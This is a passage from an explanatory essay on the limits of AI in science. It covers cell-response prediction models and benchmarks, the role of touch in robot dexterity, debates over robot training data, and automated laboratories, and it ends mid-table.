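One experiment on A or B settles the question, but experiments on C don't help, however many are run. Better reasoning helps a great deal in choosing the experiment, which is one reason people are interested in laboratories that run interventions automatically. As with the factory log, outside knowledge might replace the experiment, for example if other research shows that A's protein attaches to the DNA next to gene B and switches B on. Statistical methods can sometimes find the direction of cause from data that don't follow a bell curve, but noisy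 counts make this harder.

### Large models against simple sums

Several groups have trained large neural networks, known as foundation models, on data from millions of single cells, hoping the models would learn how genes affect each other. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other neural networks with very simple methods.

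Their first test used an experiment on a line of leukaemia cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated this with five random splits and measured the error over the 1,000 most active genes. The simple method adds the two separate effects:

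prediction for both = result with A + result with B − untreated result

The numbers are logarithms of gene activity. If a gene has a value of 5 in untreated cells, 6 when A is raised and 7 when B is raised, the predicted value when both are raised is 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. This method uses no data on pairs, but all seven networks made substantially larger errors than it did.

Adding the two genes' separate effects is hard to beat because the sum is usually right. In the full dataset, only 5,035 of 124,000 results (about 4%) clearly differed from it. But those are the cases biologists would want a model for, and none of the networks found them better than a method that predicts no change from untreated cells. The networks rarely predicted that two genes together would have a larger effect than the sum, and they were usually wrong when they did. Three of them gave nearly the same answer for most genes,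 whichever pair the biologists had altered.

Another test used three knockdown datasets from two cell lines and covered genes that were not altered in the models' training data. No network consistently beat a prediction of the average result across all the knockdowns in training. A simple linear model that also had knockdown results from the other cell line did best. As the three-gene example would lead us to expect, training on interventions clearly helped, while training on large collections of single cells helped only slightly.

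Some of the failure was due to the networks rather than the data. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave their linear model what one foundation model, scGPT, had learned about each gene, the linear model predicted as well as scGPT or better. They had asked the networks' developers to check their code, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but they tested only four datasets. Other groups have since found much the same. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple method that beat the best networks, and *Systema* found that averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets.

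### Disputes about how to keep score

Defenders of the large models reply that these tests use the wrong measures. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) summarises the argument that the metrics are miscalibrated. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

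They have a point, as a simple example shows. Suppose a knockdown raises 30 genes by 1 unit each and leaves 970 unchanged. One model predicts no change at all. Another predicts a rise of 2 units in those 30 genes and none in the rest. Both are wrong by 1 unit on 30 genes, so they have the same squared error. But only the second model would help a biologist find the affected genes, and a measure based on correlation would give it a perfect score.

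This can't explain all the poor results, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used a correlation measure and several other sets of genes, and reached the same overall result. Correlation can also make a model look better than it is. Many treatments set off similar stress responses in cells, so a model may score well by predicting the same response every time.

The measured responses that a model is meant to predict are also noisy, so two runs of the same experiment often agree only modestly. If two equally noisy runs have a correlation of 0.5, a model that predicted the true response perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either run. A model that scored 0.6 would be at about 85% of that maximum, even though its score might look mediocre. Developers therefore need to repeat their experiments to find out how much a model could still improve.

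### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a public contest to settle some of these arguments. For the first contest, in 2025, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after knocking down 300 genes. Contestants received some of the results and had to predict the rest. More than 300 teams submitted final entries.

The scoring also had problems. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error across genes. Since the rules didn't penalise this, the best teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of these rewarded models for making the effects of different knockdowns easy to tell apart, and teams found they could raise this score by exaggerating their predictions. The winners combined a neural network with ordinary statistics because networks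 alone "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025), by another contestant, reports that a type of model first published in 1970 came 15th.

The 2026 contest used six measures and a harder task. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants had to predict the effects of knockdowns in cell lines for which they had data only on untreated cells. Arc supplied no training data but let teams use any they could find. The new task is closer to what doctors and biologists need, since many kinds of human cell are hard to keep alive in a laboratory, let alone experiment on.

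According to the Chinese technology publication DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the sequencing company Illumina won the Arc virtual cell competition with a score of 0.4399. The teams in second to seventh place scored between 0.315 and 0.335. At least the top five started from the results of real knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them for the new cells. Public data from a single leukaemia line already covered knockdowns of 277 of the 300 test genes.

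Illumina attributes its result to a new algorithm and to the company's Billion Cell Atlas, a dataset of gene alterations in more than 200 cell lines. The result doesn't show how much each contributed, but Illumina could find out by running the same algorithm on public data alone. The result of the runner-up, FlowState, suggests that skill with public data matters a lot. FlowState's two independent researchers collected 222 datasets from 128 studies and spent much of their effort making results from different laboratories comparable. They finished ahead of Xaira Therapeutics, whose foundation model was trained on more than 37 million cells.

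All the leading models had trouble predicting how responses differ between cell types. Arc found that the real effects of the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, but the top ten models from the validation round predicted 0.77 to 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. A real knockdown typically caused a significant change in 22 to 44 genes in the validation cells, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said current models add little to what biologists could learn by looking up the measurements from another cell line.

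### More cells or better counts

If the data are the problem, laboratories can measure more cells or measure each cell better. Gowri and colleagues studied how much better measurements help. They trained 1,670 models on cell, image and protein data with different amounts of noise, which they added by, for example, discarding some of the mRNA counts. They measured how much information each model's summary of a cell contained about a fact they had withheld, such as the age of the mouse embryo the cell came from.

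Their formula gives this information, I, in bits:

I = I_max − ½ log₂[(r + 1) ÷ (r + 2^(−2 × I_max))]

I_max is the most information the model could extract from noiseless measurements. The ratio r compares the data's signal-to-noise ratio with the level at which the model comes within about half a bit of that maximum. For cells, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the number of mRNA molecules counted.

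A model with an I_max of 3 bits extracts 0.35 bits at r = 0.01. Counting ten times as many molecules raises this to 1.38 bits, another tenfold increase raises it to 2.51, and a third raises it to 2.93. Better counts help a lot up to r = 1 and add much less after that.

By contrast, adding more cells would have helped very little. Most models needed fewer than 10,000 cells to come within 1 bit of the best they could do with unlimited cells, and the datasets contained far more. A large dataset averages out the noise in what a model learns about cells in general, but for a new cell, the model has only that cell's noisy counts.

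Better counts would help with some questions more than others. Existing counts were good enough to tell an embryo's age, but one of the better models would still have gained from more counts when predicting the proteins on a cell's surface or the activity of its neighbours. Sequencing errors hardly affected models trained on protein sequences, which could tolerate about one wrong amino acid in 1,000, many more errors than modern sequencing makes. This is another advantage that AlphaFold had over models of cells.

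Cellular Intelligence, a company whose co-founder helped lead the study, promotes it as a guide to which data to buy. The study tested only a few models, and none of its tasks was to predict the effect of a knockdown. Arc counted more than 50,000 molecules per cell for its first contest, a high count, although counts from different methods aren't strictly comparable. Better counts alone probably won't enable a model to predict how an unfamiliar type of cell responds.

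### CellGemma

The newest model is a real advance on that problem. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, trained a language model from Google DeepMind on data from 564 million cells, then on experiments with 15,905 drugs, gene alterations and other treatments. CellGemma starts from the average response and predicts only how a particular cell's response to a particular treatment will differ from it. It also receives background knowledge, such as a drug's chemical structure or which proteins are known to interact.

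CellGemma's developers compared it with eight other methods in 32 tests and scored each as a share of the best result that the noise in the data allows. CellGemma reached 49%, so about half of the achievable signal is still missing. Predicting the average response reached 33%, and the best published model that covers a similar range of treatments reached 31%. If independent tests confirm this, the earlier finding that large models can't beat the average no longer holds, partly because of better modelling. But the developers ran the comparison themselves, and it didn't include Illumina's model or Xaira's.

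Wang and colleagues then used CellGemma to search for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise. The model ranked 15,000 compounds by how much it predicted they would raise the activity of a particular gene. In the laboratory, the researchers tested some of the suggested compounds that were not in the training data. Several raised the amount of the gene's protein on the cancer cells and helped the immune cells kill them, though the effects differed between cancer cell lines. The model saved the researchers from testing thousands of compounds, but they still needed experiments to find out which suggestions worked and in which cells.

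In October 2026, Google DeepMind also joined Isomorphic Labs and Meta in putting $300 million into an international programme to collect more data for models of biology. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) puts the whole programme at $1.8 billion, though this appears to include more than $500 million that the American government had already spent. The money will pay for interventions in many more types of cell, and for new instruments, including microscopes that can show near-atomic detail inside a cell.

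## Robot hands and the missing data of touch

Nearly everyone can pick up a glass of water or find a key in a coat pocket. Robots still do many such tasks badly, even though cameras and the software that interprets their images have become very good. One explanation is that robots have had too little practice. Another is that handling things depends on touch, which many robots lack and which video doesn't record.

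### What a camera misses

When a finger and thumb hold up a glass, the friction on its two sides has to support its weight W:

2 × μ × F ≥ W

F is the force each digit applies, and μ is the coefficient of friction, which depends on the surfaces. A 300-gram glass of water weighs about 2.9 newtons. A dry glass and a soapy one may look the same in a photograph, but each digit must press with at least 2.9 newtons if the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, and at least 7.4 newtons if it is soapy and μ is 0.2.

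A camera image sometimes shows force indirectly. A sponge changes shape when a hand squeezes it, so software that models how sponges deform can estimate the force from the picture. A solid block of glass gives little such evidence, because 7.4 newtons will compress it by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. A camera can also detect an object slipping, though often too late. At 30 frames a second, a glass that comes loose falls half a centimetre by the next frame and over 2 centimetres by the one after. When a hand reaches into a bag, the camera may capture nothing useful.

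A robot could avoid the problem by always pressing with 10 newtons, which is enough for both glasses. This is the kind of error-tolerant solution Bostrom had in mind, but the same force would crush a paper cup.

### What people do with numb fingers

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, cites an estimate that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to stretching of the skin. One kind detects the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

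Brooks describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see the matches and feel with the rest of her hand and her muscles.

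That is only one person, but Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) tested 11 in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*. The volunteers moved metal pegs 6 millimetres wide into holes 6.5 millimetres wide. A surgeon then numbed the thumb and first two fingers of one hand with an injection. Before the injection, the volunteers could feel two points 3 to 4 millimetres apart as separate. Afterwards, they couldn't tell two points apart even at 15 millimetres.

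With a numb hand, participants still completed the task, but more slowly and with altered forces. They also watched that hand much more closely, even when it was empty. In the first of the two experiments, their eyes normally led their hand by about 159 milliseconds as they placed the pegs, but numbness reduced the lead to 73 milliseconds. Vision partly replaced touch, which left their eyes less free to look ahead to the next peg.

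People can also make up for lost feeling by pressing harder, as volunteers did in *Role of Tactile Noise in the Control of Digit Normal Force* when they wore rubber thimbles over their fingertips. They may need less extra force with heavier objects. *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits* found little change in grip force when people with numbed fingers lifted a 665-gram object using three or five digits. Earlier studies that found excessive force had used lighter objects and a simple pinch.

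The volunteers in the peg experiment managed one fiddly task with only sight and muscle sense. But they had decades of experience with fingers that could feel, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot could learn the task with those two senses alone.

### Taking touch away from a robot

In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a robot arm at the Toyota Research Institute. They trained it with and without touch, using the same demonstrations and learning method. The robot always had one camera on the scene and another giving a first-person view. The researchers could add a camera on its wrist, cheap pressure-sensing pads on its two fingers, or both. For the three tasks in the table, the robot made 60 attempts with each combination.

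| Task | Two cameras | With wrist camera | With touch | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker from an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Put a plug in a socket | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped more than the extra camera on all three tasks, although the difference on the plug task could be due to chance. Touch mattered much less for putting things in a box in plain view. With the wrist camera on, the robot placed a rigid block correctly 60% of the time whether or not it had touch.

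Adding the wrist camera to touch seems to have worsened performance on two of the tasks. These drops may be chance, but if they are real, they resemble Musk's complaint that radar made Tesla's estimates worse. The study used one robot, and it trained each version only once, so another training run might change the figures.

Yang, Tangri and colleagues retrained the robot for each set of sensors, which is the fair way to compare them. *FELT* (2026), which describes a system that generates touch signals from camera images, shows how much this matters. Across four tasks, robots with real touch succeeded in 63% of attempts, and robots trained on vision alone in 45%. When the researchers replaced the touch readings of a robot trained with touch with zeros, it succeeded in only 36%. Measuring the value of touch by switching it off would therefore have given 27 percentage points instead of 18, overstating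 it by about half.

Sight and touch matter at different stages of a task. In *DexTac* (2026), a robot hand that stayed in contact with a syringe throughout succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts with vision and 17 without it. In another syringe task, removing vision cut its successes from 17 to 10.

### A more capable mind without touch

These robots used fairly small networks, so a more intelligent system might still manage without touch. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, using GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The model studied expert demonstrations, wrote itself a guide to each task, and then controlled a simulated robot arm directly. One task was to insert a tube into a hole.

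In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a task of the same name from the same set of simulated tests. They built their controller on π0.5, a robot model that the company Physical Intelligence released in 2025. Together, the two papers give a rough comparison of better reasoning with better sensing.

| Controller | Without touch | With touch |
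|---|---|---|
| Based on π0.5 | 25% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31% | 99% |

Touch added 60 percentage points to π0.5 and 68 to Astra. Replacing π0.5 with Astra added 6 points without touch and 14 with it, so better reasoning helped more when the robot could feel what it was doing. But touch isn't enough by itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues also list an older, smaller controller that had touch but inserted the tube only 24% of the time.

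In one recorded attempt with touch sensing, Astra pushed the tube almost straight down, felt the soft fingertips deform, and pulled back. It tried leaning to the left, with the same result. When it leaned to the right, the fingertips deformed less, so it kept going and the tube went in. This is active sensing, as with the spider that turns to look at a fly. Without touch, Astra also pushed and retried, but it barely changed its angle because it couldn't tell which failed attempts had come close.

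The result comes from a simulation, where friction is simpler than in a kitchen and everything can pause while the model computes, whereas a real glass would keep falling.

### What sight can learn from touch

A robot may be able to work without touch sensors if it can learn from one that has them. Yang, Wang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network that used cameras and touch, then a "student" network that used only cameras. For each recorded situation, they adjusted the student to bring its movements and internal calculations closer to the teacher's. This is like using a few test cars with lidar to train a camera-based neural network for all the others.

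In 20 attempts at each of four real tasks, an ordinary vision-only robot succeeded 50% of the time, the student 72.5% and the teacher 76.25%. The student had no more live information than the ordinary robot, so the pictures must have contained clues that ordinary training had missed. For example, traces of writing beside an eraser show that the robot needs to wipe there again.

On other tasks, the student learned almost nothing from its teacher. These were simulated.

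| Task | Vision only | Student | Teacher with touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a tube in a hole | 25% | 25% | 85% |
| Identify an object by grasping it | 48% | 51% | 99% |
| Pull out a key | 36% | 42% | 62% |

Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their results whether the images lacked the information or the training failed to extract it. Astra, a far more capable system, managed only 31% on the hole without touch, so the images probably don't contain much more that would help. Different cameras might capture more. The real robot's touch sensors were tiny cameras, each filming the back of a soft gel pad as it deformed, so the important difference was having a camera inside the finger.

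### Brooks on learning from video

Brooks wrote his essay in 2025, when Tesla and Figure, another maker of humanoid robots, were planning to train their robots largely on video of people using their hands. Tesla's workers each wore five cameras while folding T-shirts and picking things up. Brooks thinks this can't work, because the videos leave out most of what the hands are doing.

He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But he argues that in each case engineers had already spent decades learning how to record the signal so that a person elsewhere could make sense of it. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent way to record a touch, store it and replay it to someone else. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most learn which movement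 to make for each set of sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The experiments support Brooks's view that robots need touch, but they give less support to his claim that touch needs its own long tradition of engineering. Yang, Tangri and colleagues turned the pressure readings into grey images and passed them to a network first trained on ordinary photographs, and success rates still rose sharply. Astra's behaviour at the hole also looks much like following a plan and adjusting it by touch.

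Researchers have begun to record touch from people too. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a 70% average success rate over five tasks for a robot that learned from such recordings, compared with 26% for a version that used only vision. Part of the gain came from training the robot to predict what it would feel next. Without that, but with touch still switched on, it managed 42%. So Brooks may be right that video is the wrong data and too pessimistic about how long it will take to collect the right data. (His own company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors keep asking him why he doesn't build humanoids.)

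### The hundred-thousand-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) focuses more on the quantity of data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest comparable robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data. His method of converting data into years comes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

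A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The training text in LeCun's early estimate comes to about 7.5 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, a person would take

7.5 trillion ÷ 250 = 30 billion minutes ≈ 57,000 years

to read it, and the images would take longer still. Goldberg then says that, at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This assumes that robots need as much data as language models do, and that companies will go on collecting about one year's worth each year. It also counts only video paired with a record of the robot's motor commands.

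The second assumption is already out of date. In November 2025, Generalist announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. By the following April, it had over 500,000 hours. At 10,000 hours a week, the company would need about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of data, or about 11 years if the weekly rate doubled every year.

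The first assumption may be wrong as well. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so Generalist already has as many hours of data as 31 four-year-olds. If a robot trained on all that data still can't dress a doll, it probably needs something besides more hours. The child also has touch sensors all over its body and a prior from evolution.

Goldberg also considers video and simulation as sources of data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from it. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but he calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

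Goldberg therefore wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots can do useful jobs now and collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels. He expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, but disagrees with the optimists about when.

### Varying the physics, and practice

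Engineers usually deal with an inaccurate simulator by varying its physics at random. They train the robot in thousands of simulated worlds, each with slightly different friction, weights and motor delays, in the hope that the real world will fall within the range. If the simulated glasses have coefficients of friction from 0.2 to 0.5, a robot can succeed by always pressing with 7.4 newtons, or by pressing lightly, beginning to lift, and tightening its grip if the glass slips. Always pressing with the same force requires no information about the particular glass, while starting with a light grip also works for paper cups but requires the robot to detect the slip.

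*Dex-X* (2026) combined human videos with simulated practice, then tested the result on a real robot hand. The hand picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts with sight and touch, 14 without sight and 11 without touch. In the simulator, a yes-or-no contact signal worked about as well as measuring force in three dimensions. A robot hand may therefore need far fewer touch receptors than the 17,000 in a human hand, at least for picking up a cube.

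Robots can also improve by trial and error on the real task. A robot that drops a soapy glass learns that its own grip was too weak, which no video could have shown it. Generalist says that learning from experience helped its latest model work faster than the people who demonstrated the tasks.

### Half a million hours

That model, GEN-1, is the best evidence for the optimists. It first learned from data from sensors that people wore during millions of activities, and then needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task. In April 2026, Generalist reported that GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99%, compared with 64% on the same tasks for its previous model and 19% for a model with no earlier training. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, roughly a third of the time earlier models took, and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help.

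If these figures hold up, Goldberg was wrong that most of the data must come with robot motor commands. But Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself. The averages match the comparisons it published for three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Generalist also says it did not reach 99% on some of the tasks it tried.

The company's broader claim is that performance improves predictably with data. It fits the error in predicting a person's next movement with the formula

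L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

where D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21%, and another tenfold increase would cut the remainder by 21% again. Generalist found that success rates on real robots rose with more data too, in tests where the evaluators didn't know which model they were watching.

The error can't fall towards zero as the data grow, as it does in this formula, if the recordings leave out something that people were reacting to. Suppose half the recordings show someone lifting the dry glass with 2.9 newtons and half show someone lifting the identical-looking soapy one with 7.4. A model that minimises its squared error will learn to press with about 5.2 newtons, and it will drop the soapy glass however many recordings it is trained on. The error would then level off above zero, at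 a height that depends on the task and on which sensors people wore.

Outside tests of robot models give much lower scores than Generalist's own tests, though the scores are for a different company's model. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 30 tasks with simulated human-like hands. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first, with an average score of 24.4%. On the main tasks in each group, it scored 60% at turning knobs and similar parts but 3% at fitting parts together. It had at most 50 demonstrations of each task, so the test measured how quickly it learns more than how good it could become. KineDex, a model designed to use touch, averaged about 20%, which suggests that lack of skill as well as lack of touch is holding these robots back.

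### Forecasts and what would refute them

According to The Robot Report, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expect humanoids to perform surgery, replace factory workers or act as butlers within a few years. Brooks considers it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots to match human workers at manual jobs within decades. He thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, arriving in late 2035 at the earliest.

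If a company made a profit from such humanoids in 2030, Brooks's date would be wrong. That would not refute his argument about data if the robots had learned from recordings of touch. Refuting that argument would take a robot that learned from video alone and worked without touch sensors. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed 15 suitable tests, all within the ability of an eight-year-old. In one, the robot hangs up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out, and fastens at least one button. In another, it cleans peanut butter off its own hand. Folding towels would be weak evidence against Brooks, because Holson already accepts that a robot can do that by sight, with a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres.

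A success rate that stayed near 30% on tasks like the hidden hole while the training data grew a hundredfold would count most strongly against the view that more video will be enough. Generalist makes a less specific forecast, that each new model will master harder tasks with less data for each. Independent tests in unfamiliar homes could count against that forecast if the 99% fell to about the scores of π0.5. Goldberg gives no date, but he would have to revise his estimate of the gap if a general-purpose robot appeared after only a few hundred years' worth of data.

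## Automated laboratories that gather their own data

GPT-6 Astra was running small experiments when it leaned a tube one way and then the other to feel for the hole. A very capable AI overseeing a laboratory could do this on a much larger scale. It could choose which chemicals to mix next, design a better instrument, or pick out suspicious entries in an old dataset and have someone measure them again. Even if no reasoning can recover what was never measured, the AI can arrange the measurement. How much time this saves depends on how well the AI chooses its experiments and how long each one takes.

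### Choosing the next experiment

Suppose one of eight parts in a machine is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and a test can show whether a group of parts contains the fault. Testing the parts one by one may take seven tests (if the first seven parts pass, the eighth must be faulty). An engineer can always find the fault in three tests by testing half of the parts that could still be faulty each time (four, then two, then one).

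Statisticians rank possible tests by expected information gain, the mutual information between a test's result and what the experimenter wants to know. If one of eight parts is faulty and each is equally likely to be the one, the uncertainty is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Testing four parts together leaves four candidates whatever the result, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. Testing a single part finds the fault one time in eight and otherwise leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the gain is only 0.54 bits. The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Among a million parts, halving the candidates each time finds the fault in 20 tests, while testing parts one at a time takes about half a million tests on average.

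The instrument still limits how quickly the AI can find the part. If it can test only one part at a time, even the best strategy takes about 4.4 tests on average for eight parts, and the AI would have to design another instrument to do better. If it can test groups but one result in ten is wrong, each test provides at most 0.53 bits of information, and finding the part reliably takes at least six tests instead of three.

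The calculation also covers only the explanations the experimenter has thought of. If the fault is in the wiring, every group of parts will pass, and after three passes the engineer will confidently blame the one untested part.

If each test takes a day, finding the one faulty part among eight by halving takes three days. An engineer with three test benches can find it in one day by numbering the parts in binary from 000 to 111 and having each bench test the parts with a 1 in a different one of the three places. Together, the three results give the faulty part's binary number. Adding more benches can't shorten the search further, because a single test still takes a day.

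### Amodei's tenfold speed-up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, based a forecast for science on limits like these in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The forecast concerns "powerful AI", which he defines both there and in *The Adolescence of Technology* as, among other things, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

Amodei argues that extra intelligence does little for a scientist who is short of something else the work needs, just as, in economics, extra farmhands do little for a farm that is short of land. The limits he lists include the pace at which cells divide, data that don't exist, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

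Even so, he thinks AI could speed up discovery in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. The AI he has in mind does everything a biologist does, including directing experiments, rather than only analysing data. He also thinks it would work around some of the limits over time. For example, it might build instruments to collect missing data, or learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals.

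Ten is a demanding figure. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for things AI can't hurry, and AI does everything else s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If w is 0.1, the speed-up stays below 10 however large s becomes. If w is 0.5, it stays below 2. Amodei can therefore be right only if biologists spend less than a tenth of their time on this kind of waiting, AI finds ways to shorten the wait, or laboratories run many more projects at once. Ten times as many independent projects would yield about ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each took as long as it does now. Running more projects at once wouldn't help a project that can't start until another finishes.

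Some readers thought Amodei was too timid, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from today's data, and the number of experiments people need is a poor guide to how many it would need. One argued that if the laws of physics fit on a postcard, experiments are mostly a way to save computation. Another replied that the laws don't specify the universe's starting conditions, so nobody could work out what a dog is from the laws alone.

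The postcard argument has the same problem as the falling apple, but I think the objection about existing data is sound. Amodei himself points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, and took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. They spent part of that time collecting more bacterial genomes, but a better reader of the evidence might well have developed the tool sooner.

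### Practising in a simulated world

An AI could avoid many slow experiments if it could run them in an accurate simulation. Isaac King, a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, compared this to chess programs, which became superhuman by playing against themselves. He suggested that an AI could practise in a simulated world in the same way, because the physical world also follows fixed rules.

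Timothy Lee, who writes the newsletter, replied in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He argues that a program that wins at chess on a screen has won the real game, while launching a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than launching a real one. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to leave things out, and they need to know how real rockets fail in order to tell what they can safely leave out. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. An engineer who doesn't know this will leave it out of both the design and the simulator, so the simulation won't reveal the problem.

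Lee's other main example is Waymo, which by 2021 had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, or a thousand simulated miles for each real one. This is a strong argument for simulation, but Waymo could make its simulator realistic only because it had the real miles to check it against. A general planning an invasion has no practice invasions to learn from and can't deduce the enemy's morale from first principles.

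In a comment thread at Understanding AI, Lee added that a supplier might give the wrong specifications for a part, so that the real rocket would differ from the simulated one. A reader replied that an AI could inspect the part, and that builders get new skyscraper designs right the first time by using simulation and records of past projects. The reader asked why, if more data can reduce the number of tests from ten to one, it couldn't reduce it to zero.

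Good simulation seems to reduce the need for prototypes. It can replace an expensive test of a whole rocket with cheap tests of its parts. But engineers are still taking measurements when they inspect a part, or drill holes at a building site to find out what the ground is made of. Simulation works best for materials such as steel, which engineers have measured for well over a century, and worst for things like a new drug in a human liver.

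### Forty-one new materials, or none

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California was an early test of a laboratory that runs itself. It tried to make powders that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software chose a recipe, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an instrument recorded how the product scattered X-rays. Machine-learning software then inferred from the X-ray pattern what the robots had made. If it was the wrong substance, the system tried another recipe. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab tried about 350 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of its 58 targets.

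In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) checked the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded that the lab had not made any new materials. They found that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the original predictions neglected disorder.

Disorder matters because it changes the repeating pattern of atoms in a crystal. Suppose a compound contains equal numbers of two metals, P and Q. In an ordered crystal, they might alternate along a row, so the pattern repeats every two atoms. In a disordered crystal, each position holds P or Q at random, and the average pattern repeats every atom. The ordered crystal's longer pattern produces extra peaks in the X-ray data. But if P and Q have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, so the extra peaks are faint and easy to misjudge.

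The calculations had predicted ordered crystals, each a new material, but Leeman and colleagues argued that the powders were very often disordered compounds that chemists already knew. The software checked each powder for the predicted crystal, so another thousand recipes judged in the same way would have produced more of the same mistakes. A chemist could have caught many of them by looking more carefully at the faint peaks in the X-ray data, or by using neutrons, which can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

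The A-Lab's leaders defended the experiment as a demonstration of automated synthesis, while accepting that people could analyse the patterns better. Their defence was reasonable, because the robots did make powders around the clock. Today's AI would probably also do better at the analysis, where the problem was interpretation as much as measurement.

### GPT-5 and 480 plates

In a more recent run, OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the run in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, with enough detail to show who did what.

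The method mixes an extract of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. The goal was to minimize the cost per gram of one glowing protein, which is easy to measure. Even 20 ingredients at three levels each would give about 3.5 billion possible mixtures, so the laboratory could test only a tiny fraction of them. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 mixtures, plus controls. After each round, GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round.

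| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | no earlier results; staff made the liquid handling more accurate |
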